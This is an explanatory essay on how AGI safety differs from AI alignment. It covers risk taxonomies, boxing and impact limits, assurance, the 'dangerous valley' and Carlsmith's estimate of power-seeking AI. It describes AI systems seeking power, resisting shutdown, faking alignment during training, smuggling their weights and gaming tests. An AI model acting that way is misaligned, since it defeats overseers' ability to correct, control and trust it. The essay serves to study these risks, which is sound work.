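# AGI Safety and AI Alignment: How They Differ, and How Policy Tries to Prevent Dangerous Systems and Misuse

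## What "AGI safety" and "AI alignment" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. AGI safety is the effort to keep such systems from causing catastrophes, including existential ones (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future). AI alignment is the narrower problem of building a system that tries to do what its designers or operators intend. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and they overlap heavily because a powerful system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe. But an aligned system can still do enormous harm, either by mistake or because someone uses it to do harm. Definitions of safety differ on whether these cases count as safety failures.

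### Which systems count as AGI

Most definitions of AGI require breadth, but they differ on how capable a system must be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. It uses test batteries that psychologists give to people, and covers ten abilities, including reading and writing, each worth a tenth of the score. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme (2023) instead places systems on a scale. Its fourth level, "Virtuoso AGI", requires a system to match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, assumes this level. A system could pass the educated-adult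 test and still fall well short of Virtuoso AGI.

Tests for any of this are still incomplete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, rates DeepMind's scheme as only partly testable because it specifies what a future test suite must do but doesn't supply one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, makes a start with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

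The loose meaning of "AGI" affects public debate. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Even on a single test, scores can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the test-maker's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

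The study of risk doesn't depend much on which systems are labeled AGI. Shah and colleagues note that different severe harms require different capabilities, so there is no single level at which AI becomes dangerous. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains, to future work.

### What a system tries to do and what it does

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AGI safe, distinguishes alignment from safety. He calls an AGI aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, so the term applies only to systems that have something like motivations. He calls an AGI safe if its actual behaviour causes nothing its designers would consider a catastrophic accident. Byrnes thinks the two are closely related in practice, though either can occur without the other.

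Byrnes uses "AGI safety" to mean preventing accidents. If a murderous person used an AGI to kill everyone, and the system performed as its designers expected, he would still call that a success for AGI safety. He admits that this sounds odd, but compares it to nuclear weapons safety, which covers weapons that do damage when nobody meant them to, and not deliberate, authorised launches. He regards deliberate attacks with AGI as a real problem too, but uses a different term for them.

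*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. It defines safety as robustness against harmful malfunctions in the settings that a system's makers intended and could foresee. Baum's example is an agent built to find and exploit weak points in critical infrastructure. If terrorists use it and essential services collapse, the agent still counts as safe under this definition because it did not malfunction. Baum accepts this result because requiring good purposes would make every judgement of safety depend on a moral standard, and would confuse whether a system is safe with whether its purpose is good.

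Byrnes's division of the work is reasonable for engineers, but it suits legislators less well because they have to protect people from attacks as well as accidents. "AGI safety" therefore also has a broader meaning, which is that AGI causes no catastrophe, whether through accident, deliberate misuse or competition. Shah and colleagues, for example, make misuse central to a document with "AGI safety" in its title. The broad sense is the better default for policy questions, with "narrow safety" as the term for Byrnes's sense.

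"Alignment" also has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Under intent alignment, the system tries to do what its principal (the person or body whose instructions it should follow) intends. Under value alignment, it acts on good or widely shared values, whatever the principal says. In another of Baum's stories, philosophers discover the one true moral theory and engineers build it into every household robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping and never sees it again, because the theory directs it to dig wells and deliver medicine to people who need help more. The robot has value alignment without intent alignment, and the terrorists' infrastructure agent has the reverse.

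David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* why the gap may widen. A translation app doesn't need to share its user's values, because it only has to translate when asked. But if an agent acts on its own guesses about what its owner would want next, and its values differ somewhat from the owner's, it may do things the owner dislikes, and the owner may be unable to take back control. He writes that how closely the values would have to match is an open question. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment more modestly, as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. Intent alignment is the more useful default here, if only because it separates the question of whether a machine obeys from that of who gives the orders.

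### How the two words changed

The worry is older than both terms. Baum traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they give it.

Krueger tells the later history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* and its sequel. Around 2015, researchers who feared that AI might cause human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety". In his view, they wanted respectability and gained some by grouping their concern with less alarming ones, such as preventing self-driving car crashes. Some of them later popularised "existential safety" to distinguish their original concern from the others. At about the same time, others began to use "alignment" for the hard technical problem of building a system whose aims match yours so well that you can delegate to it and trust it not to act against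 you. The word later came to refer also to the community that worried about this problem, and to any technical work meant to keep AI from destroying humanity.

"Alignment" took on a commercial meaning with GPT-3, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a short list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. The model could already translate, and alignment techniques made it a product by training it to behave as if it wanted to follow instructions. Krueger writes that many AI researchers then began using "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want. The term originally concerned what a system wants, so a model that fails a task only because it does not know how to do it is not misaligned.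 The meaning has shifted so far that a researcher recently told Krueger he did alignment and none of "that crazy safety stuff".

Krueger took part in the history he describes, and he is arguing for a position. He believes that the loose uses of "alignment" are all too reassuring. He argues that a company that calls its model aligned is reporting an impression, because nobody has solved the separate problem of checking whether a model is aligned, which he calls assurance. Still, other documents support the outline of his account. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a forum post, preferred "alignment" because people took "safety" to mean a harmless and useless machine, and it already predicted that a new word would soon be needed.

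The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues shows how the terms were used before the field became more commercial. It uses "AGI safety" as the umbrella term for value specification (giving a system the right goals), reliability (making it keep them), corrigibility (making it accept correction), security against attackers, safe learning, intelligible decisions and the consequences for society. It treats aligning a system's goals with those of its supervisor as part of value specification. Its policy section opens with a study by 14 organisations of how people might misuse AI, so the broad sense of safety was already in use by 2018. But only one of the research agendas in the review, from the Future of Life Institute, covered the consequences for society, and Everitt and colleagues remarked that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist.

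### Four sources of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers by who or what drives them, reasoning that different drivers call for different defences. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary, and the system causes harm without knowing that it will because the world is complicated. Structural risks arise from incentives, culture and the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented the harm.

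"Knowingly" covers more here than in ordinary speech. DeepMind's test is whether the reason for the harmful output lay in the system or its training, where the system could in principle have predicted it. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group counts as misaligned even if it cannot report that it does so, provided that a probe of its internal activations could find the cause. A joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it, counts as a mistake because the reason for the harm lay outside the system and its training. Misalignment in this sense includes many ordinary statistical failures as well as deliberate scheming.

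Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and do not cover every risk. The areas group risks more by the remedies they need than by the events involved. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. This would involve both misalignment and misuse, and a developer would want defences against both.

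Much of this scheme goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019); Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind plan. Analysts at the time divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, and how a malicious user or careless engineer might have acted differently. Often, a change in that one person's behaviour would have left the level of risk about the same. They give the example of the First World War, which some historians blame partly on railway timetables that forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. DeepMind kept misuse and structural risk as categories, and in effect split accidents in two according to what the system knew.

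Their other example shows that an apparent accident can have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. At the time, the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit. People still disagree about how to classify this kind of negligence.

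### One blackout, sorted four ways

In DeepMind's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, which causes an outage. Suppose the outage spreads across a continent and lasts for months, so that everyone agrees it is a catastrophe. Each row below describes a different way this same blackout could come about.

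| What lay behind the blackout | Risk area | Failure of alignment? | Failure of narrow safety? | Failure of broad safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know that the line was weak | Mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent knew that the line would fail and that its developer would object, and overloaded it anyway | Misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An operator who wanted a blackout ordered the agent to cause one | Misuse | Usually no | No | Yes |
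| For years, rival utilities had run their agents ever closer to the limit, and restraint by any one of them would not have prevented the collapse | Structural | No | Arguable | Yes |

The agent's log of commands could be identical in the mistake and misalignment cases, so an investigator would have to look inside the model, or at its training, to tell them apart. The misuse row includes "usually" because the developer may have trained the agent to refuse such orders, in which case the agent did what the operator wanted but not what its designers intended. Each designer of the rival utilities' systems would certainly call the collapse an accident, but it is hard to attribute it to any one system's behaviour.

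If the developer itself orders the blackout to break a political opponent, the case falls outside all four areas. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, and nothing here does. The agent is aligned, and it is safe under the narrow definition but not the broad one.

### Where policy comes in

Alignment is a property of a system, so according to Shah and colleagues, an examiner can in principle assess misalignment from the model alone, at least for given inputs, whereas assessing the other three areas requires looking at how and where people use it. Broad safety also depends on who builds these systems, how many exist, and who can access them. If one developer installs safeguards and its rivals do not, an attacker can switch to a rival's model. For reasons like this, Shah and colleagues call governance equally important, "if not more"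 so, even though their own subject is technical.

Solving alignment would also leave open whose intentions AI systems serve. Krueger expects competitive pressure to decide much of this, aligning systems with companies that care about profit or small groups that want to seize power. In a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he described safety as expensive and a common good, which leaves each developer with too little incentive to invest in it. Keeping a human in the loop, for instance, gets harder and more expensive.

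Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change those incentives for every developer at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle to this is regulators' lack of money and competence. No international body has the authority to do the same across countries. Governments would have to agree on limits, find technical means to monitor compliance, and credibly threaten to punish violations.

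## How a system can be aligned but unsafe, or safe but unaligned

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, and narrow safety concerns what it actually does, so designers could in principle get one without the other. Byrnes looked for ways this might happen and found few he thought realistic. He concluded that it is not strictly true that alignment is necessary and sufficient for safety, but that it is very close to true for the brain-like AGI he studies. His conclusion depends partly on a premise about how developers compete, and policy could change that competition.

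### Aligned but unsafe

An aligned AGI could cause a catastrophe if its designers asked for the wrong thing. Byrnes borrows an example from *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* by alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. It never occurs to him to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, so the model, which would have answered yes, doesn't mention it. The plans can't be withdrawn, and soon anyone can use them to build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

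Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. Powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people to understand, where people are also least likely to spot the dangers. Removing a hazard once, in the design, is more reliable than expecting users to avoid it every time. He recalls a story about a plane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem.

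The generator failure is hard to classify. One reader of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* replied that the scenario is about misuse, because easy access to such a dangerous technology would threaten the world even if every model were aligned. Under DeepMind's test, the model might count as misaligned, since it could have predicted the harm. Byrnes counts it as aligned because it was trying to do what its designers had in mind.

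A well-meaning system can make a mistake even when the request is sound. In Byrnes's other example, the designers ask an aligned AGI to build a more capable successor that is also aligned. The AGI tries but gets the successor's motivations wrong, and the successor escapes control and kills everyone.

Byrnes is modestly optimistic about both kinds of failure, because anyone who has solved alignment can build AGIs that sincerely want to help and can start by asking them what to do and how. A single question would have exposed the danger in Wentworth's generator. But Byrnes cautions that this remedy would fail if developers learned to align AGIs for some tasks and not others. A system might then faithfully solve an engineering problem but be unreliable when helping people think about the future or their own values.

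Recent work on using AI for alignment research suggests this caveat matters. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each agent tried to fix one known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tests chosen in advance measured whether the fix worked. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Agents also tried to game the tests, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

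Many questions about safety have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging whether the next model is safe involves several such tasks. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people are worst at noticing. Agents with no hidden agenda could therefore produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, and their developers could release a misaligned successor. This is close to Byrnes's second example, except that people check the work and approve it. Asking an aligned AGI for help looks more promising for fixing known faults than for confirming that none remain.

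Asking also fails when nobody knows the answer yet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes useful for causing harm. Even a system with good motives would have had no reason to refuse the original work.

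Safety engineers have a general reason not to equate alignment with safety: they separate specifying what a system should do from finding out how it could cause harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that AI developers have merged these tasks by treating a system that meets its intent as safe, and holds that risk assessments and outside oversight remain necessary however good the intent. Byrnes could accept most of this, since he expects an aligned AGI to help with the risk assessment but doesn't claim that it makes one unnecessary.

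### Safe but unaligned

Other plans leave a system's motivations alone and try to keep those motivations from causing harm. Byrnes considers four such plans and thinks each is either unworkable or so restrictive that the system would be of little use.

The most literal plan is to seal the AGI in a box, with no internet connection and no machinery to control, where its owners can unplug it at any time. Byrnes thinks people could build such a box if they really tried. He admires a 2020 design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter that has airtight seals, laser interlocks and a Faraday cage. The cage blocks radio signals, which a computer can send using its own memory chips. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, could isolate the AGI in software, but would make it far more expensive to run.

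An AGI is harder to contain when people want to use it. Byrnes describes a perfectly safe procedure: run the AGI in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, cut the power, burn the box unopened and launch the ashes into the sun. Nobody would pay for an AGI they couldn't use. But if a person reads the AGI's answers and builds things from its blueprints, the AGI can affect the world outside the box through that person. Byrnes still wants developers to have secure boxes, especially early in training, when an AGI's goals are unpredictable and its developers are still trying to shape them. Some researchers hope to get valuable work from an untrusted model by restricting and monitoring it. Byrnes supports this approach but doubts that it would be enough for brain-like AGI.

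Developers could instead hide facts from the system. An AGI that knew only mathematics and didn't know humans existed would not try to trick them. Keeping it ignorant would be hard, because it might examine how it works and guess that somebody built it. Byrnes's larger objection is that such an AGI would do little besides produce interesting proofs. He sees the same problems with running an AGI in a simulated world without telling it that the world is simulated, although he thinks such simulations are well worth using as tests.

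Impact limits would let a system act in the real world, but only in small ways, so it could make a sandwich but not remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Developers would need a way to measure impact. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed penalising an agent for changes in its ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. An agent that seized resources would then be penalised whatever it wanted them for.

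Rohin Shah, who later led the work on DeepMind's safety plan, doubts that any measure can meet three requirements at once:

- **Objectivity:** it does not depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it rules out every catastrophic plan.
- **Usefulness:** it leaves the system able to do worthwhile things.

A rule that penalises everything except doing nothing is objective and safe, but useless. Loosening it without reference to human values is risky because some catastrophes start with an act that looks small. Shah gives the example of a design for an elderly-care robot, which people might use to work out how to build an unaligned AGI. Wentworth's generator poses a similar problem for rules that allow only reversible actions, since nobody can take back information once it has been shared.

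Shah said that he had not proved his claim. Turner replied that researchers had wrongly called problems with impact measures insoluble before, and that it is hard to tell an impossible problem from an unsolved one. But Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on such measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she mostly agreed with Shah. Her interviewer had asked how steering a hurricane into a major city differs from side effects that nobody minds, other than that people care about the city.

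If one of the three had to be dropped, Byrnes would drop objectivity. The result might be an AGI that follows human norms about what to leave alone. He can see a brain-like AGI doing this only if it wants to, and giving an AGI the right wants is alignment. He therefore objects that impact limits are not really an alternative to alignment for the systems he studies.

The last plan is to build tools instead of agents. Holden Karnofsky, then a sceptic about AI safety research, suggested in 2012 that an AI could be something people use, with no aims of its own. He later changed his mind, but the idea has persisted. In Wentworth's scenario, the language model is a tool and the world still ends up full of homemade warheads, which counts against the plan. He compares people using powerful tool AI to a two-year-old playing on a table saw. A reader objected that nobody thinks tools are incapable of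 harm, and that the usual argument is that a tool would not be working against its users, which would remove one class of risk. That reply seems right, but it means tool AI would only partly protect against misalignment and would not prevent harm from mistakes.

Byrnes expects tools to be safer than agents, but he doubts whether they would be powerful enough, because he thinks agents will invent things that tools cannot. Developers have been moving towards agents anyway, with products such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

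### What happens without a deadline

Byrnes considers alignment and safety nearly equivalent. In his view, alignment is nearly sufficient for safety because an aligned AGI can help its designers avoid the remaining accidents. It is nearly necessary because the other ways to make an AGI safe, such as confining it to a box to do mathematics, leave it too weak to deal with what he calls the big problem, which is that some other group will eventually build a dangerous AGI.

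The argument for necessity therefore goes beyond the single system it started with. An AGI at the bottom of the ocean easily meets Byrnes's definition of safety. It would fail only if the definition also required it to protect the world from other people's AGIs.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, explicitly requires an AGI to be useful as well as safe. Following his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, he counts an AGI as "safe" if the chance that its release kills over a billion people is no more than 50%. This is a very low bar, but Soares thinks almost all the difficulty lies in reaching it with an AGI that is powerful enough to matter. Developers can already build systems that won't destroy the world, but a safe AGI that is useless would leave humanity in the same danger as before. They need one capable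 enough to end the period in which somebody else's AGI might destroy the world. If they could build that and get the risk below 50%, he expects they would have solved most of the alignment problem and could soon push the risk much lower.

If governments agreed to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AGI, and could enforce the agreement, a safe system would no longer have to be strong enough to stop dangerous ones built by others. Developers could keep using tools and boxed systems for as long as it took to learn how to build anything more powerful, and safety without alignment would be a reasonable place to stop, at least for a while. Byrnes writes that the restrictive options amount to not making AGI, which he considers possible in principle but very challenging in practice. MIRI, in a statement that Großmann quotes, calls for a halt to all AI development until somebody has solved alignment.

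Some reasons to take risks would remain even without the deadline. The owner of a boxed AGI would still want to profit from it, and could get more out of it by loosening the restrictions, even with no rivals. An agreement would have to bind that owner too. Some people also want much more from AI than tools can provide. Soares thinks it is critically important that humanity eventually build superintelligence, because he believes that how well the universe's resources are used depends on it. For him, a halt would give humanity time to solve alignment, which it would still need to do.

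Großmann objects to waiting for a solution at all. He thinks that what counts as aligned changes as people's values and circumstances change, partly because of AI, so nobody can solve the problem once and then resume. This is a fair objection to treating alignment as permanent once achieved, but a weaker one to a halt that ends when developers can meet a specified standard and keep checking that they still meet it.

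Byrnes's claim is therefore most convincing for powerful AGI developed under competition. It applies less to a world that has limited competition, where the case for alignment depends on how much people want from these systems.

### Knowing whether a system is aligned

Whatever the policy, someone has to judge whether a system is aligned. Krueger's assurance problem is that developers might align a system and be unable to tell. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he says solving this problem could be much harder than alignment itself because developers do not write an AI's goals into its code. They reward and correct its behaviour, which he compares to training a dog with treats, and then have to guess what goals it learned. A more intelligent system might also behave well only because it detects that people are watching.

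Good behaviour and good outcomes are weak evidence of alignment. As Großmann points out, an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Ordinary AI research has an easier task, because one success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have to show what a model won't do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. If a model passes 99.9% of a set of tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative than the ones it passes.

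Mathematical proof would be better, but it has limits. Großmann cites a result that checking an alignment property across every possible input is NP-hard for a standard type of neural network, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. For systems able to run any program, no method can settle every case, even with unlimited time. These results concern the worst case, so someone could still verify a narrow property of a particular system, but they make a general certificate of alignment unlikely.

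Developers therefore have to combine many pieces of imperfect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the pieces may share flaws. Suppose three tests each miss a misaligned model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, all three could miss it one time in ten, and a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold. In most sciences, later experiments would expose this mistake, but here a catastrophe might be the first sign.

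Developers' own risk estimates reflect this uncertainty. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures as "low", up from "very low". It said it raised the rating because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The assurance problem strengthens the case for the restrictive plans that Byrnes finds inadequate, because a secure box works even if its owner has misjudged the AGI's motives. Developers who cannot tell whether a system is aligned have reason to restrict it in case it is not, so they may lose some of the usefulness that alignment was supposed to provide.

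Mistaken confidence in one system can also extend to others. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned at release. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it behave better, but the paper suggests that the world may have been better off because the company didn't. The chatbot did little harm and alerted many people to misalignment, whereas a well-behaved one might have reassured them about future systems that the same techniques could not control.

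### When partial alignment raises the danger

Even when a developer judges the risk correctly, making a system more aligned can make a catastrophe more likely. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. A very badly aligned system is so likely to cause a disaster that even a selfish developer would not release it, while a very well aligned one is fairly safe to release. Releasing a system between these extremes may benefit the developer but still be too risky for everyone else, because the developer keeps much of the profit and bears only part of the damage.

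A hypothetical example shows how wide the valley could be. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring society as a whole $50 billion, including the developer's share. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, but it could cost the developer only the $100 billion that the company is worth. On average, the developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while society gains only if it is below 0.5%. If alignment research cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, the system is four times safer, but the developer now releases it. Society's expected loss from catastrophe rises from zero to $500 billion, for a benefit of $50 billion.

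The valley can also arise earlier, when a developer decides whether to train a system that might be dangerous even before release. A developer that underestimates the risk may enter the valley without knowing it. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, since a regulator that answers to the public could block a release that only the developer would want.

A better-aligned model can also pose more risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable, and people used it with less supervision. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who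 may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. The extra risk came from greater capability, so this is not a clear case of the dangerous valley. But trust in a model's alignment is one reason to give it more freedom, which could also increase risk.

None of this shows that alignment research does more harm than good. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that it probably does, because systems that are easier to control are also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum made the wrong comparison. Yum weighed good outcomes from aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, against bad ones, such as wider surveillance. Most of these outcomes would probably happen whether or not anyone solved alignment. Yum also left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main thing alignment is supposed to prevent. Under Kirk-Giannini's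 simpler test, an alignment method is likely to help if a safe outcome is more probable with it than without it.

Whether partial alignment raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on what would happen without the method. Kirk-Giannini assumes for simplicity that AI research would continue at its normal rate. In the invented example, the system would not otherwise have been released, so partial alignment raised the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%. If a more reckless company would have released the version with a 20% chance of catastrophe, but used the safer one instead, the same research would have cut the chance from 20% to 5%.

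## The argument that misalignment is the main route to catastrophe

Researchers at MIRI consider misalignment the greatest danger from AI. The argument for this view became widely known through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to this argument, developers will build AI systems that can plan and act, but won't be able to choose their goals exactly. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so some systems will try to take power from people, and a capable enough system could take it permanently. The conclusion depends on every step, and critics disagree about which one fails.

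### From capable systems to lost control

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through the steps of this argument in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The systems that worry him have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They use a model of the world to make plans, which they carry out. Their model is good enough to predict what would happen if they had more computing power, or if people tried to turn them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the board, so it lacks the third property.

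Developers have strong reasons to build such systems. Many valuable jobs seem to require planning, and the cheapest way to train a very capable system may produce a planner whether or not anyone wants one. Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly enough to include the second case. If people want tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

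The next step concerns a model's goals, which, as Krueger noted, developers can only guess at from its behaviour. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a proposal from MIRI, that nobody can set these goals by hand in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always towards the upper right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent often ignored it and went to the upper-right corner.

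A more capable system might understand what its developers meant and still have different goals. Similarly, people evolved a taste for certain flavours because those flavours once signalled nutritious food, but learning this does not stop them enjoying artificial ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that the argument requires some systems to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well during training to avoid having its goals changed.

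A system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. It would also have reason to avoid being turned off, since that would probably stop it from achieving its goal. Researchers call this tendency for systems with very different goals to seek the same things instrumental convergence. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but it could use the atoms in people's bodies, and it has reason to gather resources and appear friendly until it is nearly certain of winning. Carlsmith describes a less exotic route to harm, in which people might be hurt simply because they were competing with the system for resources or trying to stop it.

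A misaligned system seeking power would have some advantages over people. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at two billion cycles a second, and software is much easier to copy than a brain. The system might steal money, break into other computers, run many copies of itself, or pay and persuade people to work for it. Carlsmith doesn't think it would necessarily succeed. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, and the people trying to stop the system would have AI of their own. A system better than any individual hacker could still lose to the companies and governments defending against it.

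Finally, the loss would have to be permanent. A system in control would have reason to keep it, because people who regained power might shut the system down. The result might not be a catastrophe if the system created a good future. Some people hope it would, because they expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism, since an AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

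### How the versions differ

Bostrom concentrated on a single superintelligence that pulls ahead of everyone else and comes to dominate the world. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people who build something more intelligent than themselves may end up in the chimpanzees' position. This could happen without a single dominant AI, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person rules the world.

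Carlsmith considers his version closest to Ngo's, though he finds the comparison with chimpanzees only suggestive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people decide how to train an AI and what to connect it to. Carlsmith relies less than Bostrom on sudden jumps in capability, and he gives a date and a probability for the outcome.

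Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scher and colleagues take as their starting point, they argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They differ from Carlsmith partly because they address a different question. Their claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while his estimate includes the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system before 2070 and covers systems well short of superintelligence.

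### Carlsmith's estimate

Each probability in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has come true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that row's probability were 100% and the others stayed the same.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product | Final answer if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
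| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
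| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The resulting probability is about 5%. The two premises given a 40% chance lower it the most. One is that alignment is much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and the other is that a very damaging failure would grow into a total one. If both were certain, the probability would be 32%.

Carlsmith doubts parts of this argument. Developers might remove most power-seeking tendencies by selecting hard against them in training, provided they also kept some control over what a system could do afterwards. A system that pretended to be aligned would defeat this, but pretending is a fairly specific behaviour, and developers will be looking for it. Carlsmith also questions whether the damage would keep growing. A trillion-dollar disaster, about six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible, but it would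 leave most of the world intact and frightened enough to act, perhaps by banning some kinds of system.

The two premises about building these systems look more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives a 9.9% probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

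Yudkowsky and others have objected that this way of estimating tends to give answers that are too low. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they rate each new step as less likely than it would be in that case. They also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a single step more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six steps and 12% with twenty, however strong the evidence. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, since a system that lacks one of Carlsmith's three properties might still seek power.

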